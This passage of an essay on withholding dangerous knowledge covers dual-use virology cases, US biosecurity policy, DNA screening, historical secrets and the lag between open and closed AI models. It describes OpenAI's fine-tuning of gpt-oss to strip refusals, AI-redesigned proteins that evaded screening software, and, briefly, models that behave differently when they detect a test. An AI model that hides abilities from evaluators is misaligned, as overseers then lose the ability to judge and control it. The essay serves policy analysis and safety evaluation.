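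The team had a dangerous result before anyone had thought to look for one. They published it in the *Journal of Virology* in early 2001, and Jackson said they wanted to warn people that such a thing was possible. Later that year two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal that earlier research on poxviruses should have allowed people to predict it. They may be right, but they already knew the result when they made that argument. A reviewer in 1998 would have had to think of the right earlier papers while reading a proposal about pest control.

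The danger of rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus was obvious, because it had killed tens of millions of people before it disappeared. In 2005 American government scientists and their colleagues rebuilt it to find out why it had been so deadly. The government had recently set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to advise it on dual-use research. Shortly before *Science* was due to print the scientists' paper, the health secretary asked the board to review it, and the board voted unanimously for publication.

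Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained about the last-minute request and pointed out that officials could not stop a paper merely because they found it sensitive. Under NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the research. By 2005 it was late to classify this work, because scientists had been publishing parts of the virus's genetic sequence since 1997. The board was reviewing the last step of research that others had mostly published already.

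### Two bird flu papers

By the end of 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the roughly 570 people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could become able to. With funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, while the two teams' papers were under review at *Science* and *Nature*.

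The advisory board saw the papers that autumn. In December its members unanimously asked the journals to print the general findings without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. They also asked the government to find a way to give the full papers to health officials and scientists who needed them. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat what to release, when to release it and whom to give it to as separate choices. The board's proposal varied what was released according to who would receive it.

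The journals agreed to wait while officials worked out how to do this. In January 2012, thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to this kind of experiment to allow time for discussion, but the halt lasted a year.

The plan for vetted readers was abandoned within two months. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including the two lead scientists. The group concluded that redaction would not work for these papers, because nobody could set up and regulate a system of access quickly enough under so many national and international laws. American rules offered few options between publishing research and classifying it. Export controls generally exempt published research, but a scientist who sent an unpublished method abroad might need a licence, and the Dutch government did make Fouchier apply for one. If an American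 agency held the full text, somebody might obtain it through a freedom of information request.

No one had settled who should qualify to receive the paper, either. Laboratories in many countries wanted to watch for the same mutations in wild birds and poultry, and some of those countries had supplied the virus samples that such research depends on. A list that was fair to them would have been long, and anyone on it could have leaked the paper.

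In late March the board considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The board had learned that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many people had assumed. It had also heard evidence that knowing the mutations could help people who monitor bird flu. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

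One of the six, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. Even if he was wrong, the board had reversed a unanimous recommendation in about four months, partly because its members had misunderstood how dangerous one of the viruses was. The members were well-qualified experts who had the full papers, so an editor with two referees and a deadline would presumably do worse at judging the danger.

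The board also came to the case very late. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson complains that nobody weighed the risks of the research against its benefits before the dispute began. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had helped to fund the research, argued in 2012 that a natural pandemic was more likely than an accident and that the experiments would help people prepare for one. Wain-Hobson replies that the next pandemic was a coronavirus. He is right that the ferret work did not predict it, although that doesn't make the work useless against bird flu. His complaint about timing is stronger. If the funders had weighed the risks and benefits when they read the proposals, they could have changed the experiments, and there might have been nothing to redact.

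### From a list of germs to a list of outcomes

In March 2012, on the day the board's second meeting began, the government issued a policy requiring funding agencies to look for dual-use problems earlier, by checking for seven kinds of experiment on 15 named germs and toxins. A list like this is easy to apply, but it covers only known dangers. This one included bird flu and the 1918 virus but not mousepox.

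Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that does little or no harm to people, and many scientists believe it is extinct in nature. David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues recreated it from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. The company that sponsored them hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Two leading journals reportedly rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics replied that good smallpox vaccines already existed and that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans thought the world had to accept that people could now do this. He had a point, since other scientists had built the much smaller poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002, but knowing that something is possible is still different from having a description of how it was done.

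American officials also tried stopping work altogether. In October 2014 they suspended funding for experiments that might make influenza or either of two coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause first affected 21 projects, and NIH later let about half of them resume. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such work.

A May 2024 policy combined these rules and extended them to many more germs. According to the US National Academies, it defined dual-use research of concern as research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something people could misuse. The mousepox team, however, had not anticipated its result.

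President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before institutions had to start following it. His order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a germ more harmful or more contagious. It also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and took more than 14 months.

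The United States Government (2026) finally approved its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It drops the list of germs and asks what the research might produce. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious:

- making a biological agent more harmful
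- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these categories come from a 2004 American report. He welcomes the policy and thinks it rules out both the ferret experiments and the revival of the 1918 virus. Horsepox is a harder case because the virus itself is not very dangerous to people. But the government counts an information hazard among the possible serious consequences, so the ban might have covered the horsepox paper because of what it taught people about smallpox.

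The word "achieves" covers unexpected results like mousepox. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This limits further experiments, but the scientists already know the result. Officials only suggest that journals consider reviewing such papers more strictly. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health emergencies office, adds that the government does not mean to impede the publication of basic or applied research. The United States has therefore moved most of its effort from judging papers to judging proposals.

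Work that might lead to one of the seven outcomes goes to a new independent board, which should normally decide within 90 days. The government defines "might" as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Scientists first assess their own work, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they reported no danger. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

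A scientist facing that penalty has good reason to avoid any work that might fall under the policy, and nobody is sure which work does. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research and thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, says it is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks.

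Events since 2025 support the critics. After the president's order, NIH suspended 40 projects. 虎嗅网 reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies stopped too. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that suspended work must wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up reviews. The guidance was due in November. A newsletter on the policy from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, did not mention any guidance, and noted that stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

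Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves foreign institutions or people on a government list. Using an AI model to design a virus is therefore outside the ban until somebody proposes to make the virus. *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology but have not banned funding for it.

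### Holding back the dangerous part

Since 2023 scientists have had more success with the compromise that failed for bird flu, which is to publish a finding but restrict the details. A team led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested, using only computers, whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would not recognise them. The software missed many of the redesigned versions. The team treated this as a security flaw, told the people who could fix it, and helped write a patch over several months before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The upgraded screening tools caught on average 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

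The paper describes the flaw in general terms. Anyone who wants the sensitive data or code must apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks their identity and purpose and decides which tiers of material to give them. *Science* agreed to this arrangement before publication. In 2012 no such organisation was ready, and thousands of people had a plausible claim to the details. Most readers of this paper needed only the conclusion, and the few who build screening software had already received the rest. It is too early to know whether the restriction will last, and the paper did disclose the idea that AI could fool the software.

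Laboratory tests since then suggest that the danger varies between kinds of protein. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a summary of a feature in *Nature*, reports that simple proteins redesigned to escape screening often kept their function, while enzymes stopped working. Screening software that flags every redesigned protein will therefore flag many that don't work.

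DNA suppliers have to handle those alarms. Software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and a person looks into the doubtful ones. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that a near-match takes the time of a highly paid employee, who must find out who placed the order and whether they are allowed to have the sequence. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, complains that suppliers who skip the checks can win the business. He also warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can write an unfamiliar sequence that does the same thing as a dangerous one.

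To deal with that problem, American officials set a deadline of 13 October 2026 for DNA suppliers to start looking for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a list. This requires suppliers to predict what a sequence will do, which scientists often cannot. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

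Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise the screening rules, according to PolicyRisk, but the new policy came 18 months after the order, on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, explains that federally funded scientists must now buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers who check customers and orders. The government will phase this in over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but criticises the minimum length at which suppliers must screen an order. The policy also does not cover machines that laboratories already own. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the system to customers without federal funding.

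Nobody has good figures on how many dangerous orders screening has stopped or deterred. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. The funder hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets suggest that suppliers have not yet reached those levels. Sentinel Bio also wants rules that keep an attacker from working out which suppliers might let an order through, so the defence against misuse depends partly on secrecy.

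Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, an open-weight model introduced in 2025, on more than nine trillion letters of DNA. They left out viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and reported that the model then made poor predictions about them. They kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which may be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections.

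The omission seems to have given limited protection. Rosetta Commons reports that researchers still got specialised genetic models to produce restricted viral proteins, and that others restored missing abilities by fine-tuning on public data. James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 in this way in 2025. Leaving data out of an open-weight model has little lasting effect if anyone can download the same data and train the model on it. It may deter people who lack the expertise to do so, and it could work better for data that scientists have not yet collected or published.

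For this reason some scientists now want to grade biological data by risk. In February 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University proposed a scale of "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use. Most biological data would stay open, but controls would tighten for the small part that could teach a model what makes a virus spread or kill. Only vetted researchers would work with the riskiest data. This is still a proposal, so there are no results to judge. Rosetta Commons mentions the worry that badly designed controls would hold back scientists in poorer institutions, who rely on open tools to fight disease. Somebody would also have to decide which data are dangerous, often before anyone has trained a model on them.

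### OpenAI plays the attacker

A biologist who reviews a paper can at least concentrate on one germ, whereas a model can have millions of uses. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in 2019 that AI researchers might assess risks at the start of a project, as medical researchers do, but admitted that this is hard when the aim is to build something very general. In practice, developers test a model between training and release.

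OpenAI did this in an unusually thorough way before releasing two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Eric Wallace and colleagues assumed that somebody would misuse the weights and tried to find out how much that person could gain. They trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further on difficult biology tasks, with web access, and on hacking contests in a programming environment. They called this malicious fine-tuning and used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers could not match.

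The altered gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both biology and hacking. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of the "High" danger level in its safety framework. The altered model was slightly better than other companies' open-weight models at some biology tasks, but Wallace and colleagues did not think it added substantially to what people could already download. OpenAI had outside experts review the method and then published the weights.

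Removing the safeguards first made the test realistic, but its conclusion still depends on several judgements. The biology tests measured what the model could answer, and the later laboratory trial with novices showed that this can be only loosely related to what people can do. OpenAI also set the threshold for "High" itself, and had a commercial interest in where it lay. Its own staff found the threshold hard to determine. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology while saying it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

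A "worst case" test also covers only the methods that testers know at the time. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step." The ability was already in the weights, but earlier tests had missed most of it. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve finished models, such as better prompts, extra tools and fine-tuning. Most of those they studied helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

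Models may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release. Fine-tuning a model to perform as well as possible, as OpenAI did, makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. If somebody discovered such an ability in gpt-oss after the release, OpenAI could not withdraw the model, and attackers would learn from a public warning what to try.

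### False alarms and missed dangers

A reviewer can make two mistakes, and reducing one usually increases the other. Let *p* be the probability that a result is dangerous, *M* the harm from publishing it if it is, and *F* the loss from withholding it if it is harmless. If withholding really does prevent the harm, it is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

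If missing a danger is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, a sensible reviewer would withhold any result with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.1 per cent. That includes a result that is 99.8 per cent certain to be harmless. Almost all such results would turn out to be harmless, so a long series of false alarms does not by itself prove that people were too cautious. But nobody can reliably tell a 0.2 per cent chance of danger from a 0.02 per cent one, and the loss from each false alarm may be large. Suspended tuberculosis projects, for example, concern a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

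| Case | Decision | Signs of a false alarm | Signs of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Full publication | None, since nobody raised an alarm | Nobody on the project foresaw the result; no known misuse |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | Full publication | None, since the board approved it | No known misuse |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | Redaction, then full publication | Board members had overestimated how deadly one virus was | Funders did not examine the danger beforehand; no known misuse |
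| Horsepox, 2018 | Full publication | Two journals reportedly declined it | The American list did not cover it; no known misuse |
| NIH suspensions, 2025 | Funding stopped | About half the projects concerned tuberculosis | Unknown |
| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Patch first, then vetted access to details | Some redesigned proteins did not work | The patched software still misses a few |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights published | None, since OpenAI judged the risk acceptable | Later methods could reveal more ability than the tests did |

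The entries on missed dangers are less reassuring than they look, because a rare disaster probably wouldn't appear in so few cases. Anyone who used one of these results would also have reason to hide it. False alarms are easier to find, because suspended scientists complain and people can later see that nothing happened, as with GPT-2. People who review this record will therefore tend to conclude that the cautious side was wrong, whether or not it was.

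People also rarely prove that an alarm was false. In 2013 scientists at California's health department reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin would work against it. In 2015 federal scientists reported that an existing antitoxin did. They could settle the matter with an experiment because the fear was specific and another laboratory had eventually been able to study the toxin.

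## How long can knowledge be held back?

The botulinum toxin's genes had to stay secret only until somebody tested an antitoxin. People who withhold a weapon design or an AI model usually need longer, and they rarely know how much longer. Secrets have lasted anywhere from a week to centuries. A long delay isn't always valuable, because it may hold up the wrong people, and everyone who would have used the knowledge well has to wait too.

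### Glass, forceps and fire

In 1291 the Venetian government ordered glassmakers to move their furnaces to the island of Murano. It was mainly worried about fire, but the move also made the craftsmen easier to watch. Venice forbade them to practise their trade abroad and rewarded those who stayed. For example, a master's daughter could marry a nobleman and their children would still be noble.

Around 1450 Murano's glassmakers learned to make *cristallo*, a glass clear enough to pass for rock crystal, and Venice kept the method mostly to itself for about a century. By the middle of the sixteenth century, emigrants were making Venetian-style glass in Antwerp. In 1575 Elizabeth I gave one of them, Giacomo Verzelini, the sole right to make it in England. Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest, published a book of glass recipes in 1612, but by then workshops in several countries had already hired people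 who knew the craft. The delay raised prices for foreign customers and denied the glassmakers the freedom to work elsewhere, but it caused no deaths.

The Chamberlens, a family of Huguenot refugees in England, kept a much simpler object, the obstetric forceps, secret for slightly longer. One of the family invented it, probably in the early 1600s. The forceps could deliver a living baby from an obstructed birth, when other surgeons often had to kill the baby to save the mother. Any competent smith could have copied the forceps after one look. According to tradition, the family carried them in a large gilded box, sent relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother.

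In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret of his family's forceps in Paris. The obstetrician François Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen failed after three hours, the woman died, and he made no sale. He later apologised in print for not publishing the method, explaining that his father and brothers also lived by it. By the 1730s other English doctors were describing forceps in print, and Jean Palfyn, a surgeon from Ghent, had already shown his own version in Paris. Nobody knows how many mothers and babies died in the meantime. Forceps also cause injuries when used without skill, but the family withheld them from skilled surgeons too.

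The Byzantine Empire had good reason to keep Greek fire secret, because the weapon helped to save Constantinople from Arab fleets. It was a liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy ships, and it kept burning on water. Chroniclers credit its invention to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria, in about 672. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to say that an angel had forbidden Christians to share it. The government probably also divided the knowledge, so that few people understood both the liquid and the equipment. The Bulgarians captured a supply of the liquid and 36 of the spraying tubes around 812, but they seem never to have used them.

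The Byzantines kept Greek fire from their enemies for roughly five centuries, but by 1204 they apparently could no longer use it themselves. No reliable account of the crusaders' capture of Constantinople that year mentions the weapon. The Byzantines may have lost the recipe, the skill or their source of oil. Historians still disagree about the ingredients.

How long a secret lasts depends partly on how many people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each keeper has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away each year. Three keepers, as in a family of doctors, have about a 22 per cent chance of keeping it for fifty years (0.99¹⁵⁰). Three hundred keepers, as on an island of glassmakers, have only about a 5 per cent chance of keeping it for one year (0.99³⁰⁰). Venice kept its secrets much longer than this, probably because a single deserter could not easily set up a whole workshop.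 The three cases are also unusual, because historians tend to write about secrets that lasted remarkably long, and most secrets that leaked within a month are forgotten.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element might sustain one. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons can split uranium atoms, and they published it within weeks. Physicists then needed to know how many new neutrons each split atom releases. The reaction grows if, on average, more than one of them splits another atom.

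Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to find the answer without telling Germany. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same measurement, to raise the possibility of keeping the results quiet. In March he and Enrico Fermi's group, both at Columbia University, found that uranium did release extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor not to print them yet. Joliot-Curie's team published its first result in *Nature* on 18 March.

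At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a joint delay. The French team answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. Historians also say that Joliot-Curie believed in open international science and wanted his team to be first. Szilard and Fermi gave up and let their papers appear in April. A week later the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which was too high but encouraging. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about uranium. One laboratory's refusal had ended the delay for everybody, which fits the unilateralist's curse.

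The war made secrecy much easier. In October 1939 Joliot-Curie's team left a sealed account of how to build a reactor with the French Academy of Sciences, which protected its claim to priority without revealing the method. American physicists went on publishing for some months. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson announced element 93, now called neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists complained. That summer, well before the United States entered the war, physicists were censoring themselves through a committee organised by Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Journal editors sent the committee papers on fission, and it advised them which to hold back. Authors kept their original submission dates.

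Even then, the lack of published research was a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He found that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### The graphite measurement

A uranium reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be usable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi thought this was absurd and lost his temper, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side.

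In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. His sample probably contained impurities, although some historians blame air trapped between the blocks. The German project chose heavy water instead, which it got from a single plant in Norway that Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. In the popular version of the story, the Germans would have discovered Bothe's error if Fermi had published his figure, so Szilard's request that he withhold it may have kept Germany from building a reactor.

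The claim is plausible but far from certain. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out that boron impurities could explain the high absorption. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army scientists knew purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much, while Norwegian heavy water looked sufficient. Germany also decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial bomb programme. With good graphite it might have had a working reactor by 1945, but it would still have been far from a bomb.

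Katja Grace judged that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, though his efforts probably helped later censorship develop and made physicists think about how others might use their work (reviewed in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Her judgment seems fair for 1939. The 1940 agreement was more effective because the physicists who held the important results were now on the same side and knew who the enemy was.

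### Four years to a Soviet bomb

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published an account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics, named the main ways of producing bomb material and described the factories. It left out how the plutonium bomb worked, as well as much of the chemistry and metallurgy. General Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report partly so that his scientists would know they could discuss what was in it and had to keep the rest secret.

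The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. The first American version of the report mentioned that by-products of fission nearly stopped the large reactors at Hanford. A later edition left that sentence out, and Soviet readers reportedly noticed the deletion and concluded that the problem was important.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves had talked of a delay of up to twenty years, and as late as July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

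Espionage saved some of that time. Klaus Fuchs's description gave Soviet designers a bomb to copy. As early as 1943, Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote that intelligence from Britain let his team skip some laborious steps. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence on the American one, which would mean that spying saved two or three years.

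Soviet scientists also contributed a great deal themselves. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated the conditions for a chain reaction by 1940, and in the same year Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American one. Espionage could not supply uranium, but Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, which by Khariton's account saved about a year.

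The contribution of published facts is the hardest to measure. The papers of 1939 got the Soviet work started, Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and the Smyth Report confirmed which methods had worked. But by August 1945 spies had told Soviet leaders much of what was in the report. The Smyth Report was probably more useful to the many engineers and managers who were not cleared to see the spies' material.

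According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord used the Soviet spying to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before somebody builds a very powerful system. Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for the work. The United States had a longer lead with the atomic bomb, four years, and still did not get an agreement on international control. Its 1946 proposal to the United Nations, the Baruch Plan, failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

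### How far behind open models are

Meta restricted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, but they leaked one week after the model was announced. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) dates the announcement to 24 February 2023 and the leak to 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the leaked copies taken down, but on 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

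A company can keep its weights safe and still lose its lead when a rival publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the latest date at which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favours open models, and the gap would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Epoch also thinks its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best systems.

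A general average may be the wrong figure for dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations, and none includes defenders who fight back. It also warned that the trend did not show whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the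 US government's AI testing centre, likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, provided a test of that warning. In August Z.ai claimed that the model had slightly beaten Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 on one test. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* adds that nobody had verified the results, and that by Z.ai's own figures the model was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent against 78.0.

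Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, about five months after it announced Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Using Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Both estimates may be right, since a model can be strong enough to build a complete attack and still score below Mythos Preview overall. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of an open rival.

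Estimates of the gap in general ability between open and closed models have stayed in a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September estimate of about 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that several major open models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out. On 3 December, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open model followed. Some of the disagreement between estimates therefore comes from whether they measure the gap on release day or average it over time.

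All these figures compare the dates when companies released models. They don't measure how long it takes an attacker to get a model, run it and do harm with it. A criminal with a stolen account might use a closed model on the day it is released, while a small hospital might still lack the staff or computers to run an open one a year after its release. Tom's Hardware notes that the lag is larger for open models that fit on a single server.

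### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. Its main argument is that withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, train a model on a closed model's answers, or buy access through an intermediary. The volunteers who maintain a piece of free software can probably do none of these things, so a restriction that targets the agency may delay the volunteers longer than the agency.

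The model has three groups, which are sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If a developer withholds its model, each sophisticated attacker or defender finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with the same chance in every period. If λ is the rate per year at which a group finds substitutes, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that a member of the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the weights gives them the ability at once. If *q* is how useful that ability is to them, publication adds on average

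*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to what they could otherwise do at time *t*.

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore adds more to the defenders' abilities. In general, withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

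This does not show that publication is better, because opportunistic attackers have almost no other route to a strong model. Their λ is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the full *q*, and there may be many of them. The paper therefore compares four policies by adding up the misuse by these attackers, the benefits of wide access, the help that many independent defenders give one another, and the loss from being unable to withdraw the weights. The policies are keeping control permanently, giving selected defenders early access before publishing, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing with hardly any restrictions.

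With the paper's illustrative numbers, early access for defenders followed by publication comes out best. But across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards comes out best most often, in 43.6 per cent of cases, and permanent control does so in 18.3 per cent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. With a narrower range of assumptions, permanent control's share falls to 7.7 per cent, and with a wider range it rises to 32.3 per cent. Commey says that nobody has measured the rates that determine the answer. The model is most useful as a list of what a developer would have to find out before claiming that secrecy gains time.

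Rivals who publish raise λ in the model. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose theft would succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year and independent development at 0.3, so the average wait is 1/0.5, or two years. A rival that publishes comparable models at a rate of 2.5 a year raises the total to 3 and cuts the average wait to four months. Even if the developer then stopped every theft, it would add only about nine days to the average wait, because the wait would depend mostly on when the rival published.

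The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Z.ai or Moonshot publishes weights, both groups can download them the same day. If rivals' releases are the main way people get substitutes, withholding will usually delay both groups by similar amounts, and sophisticated attackers will gain much less of an advantage than the model implies. Attackers keep the advantage if they can steal a model before any rival publishes, or if they have the computers to run a large open model and defenders don't.

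### What five months might be worth

A developer could estimate the value of withholding by multiplying the harm avoided per month by the months of delay, and subtracting the benefits lost over the same time:

value = (harm avoided per month × months) − (benefits lost per month × months)

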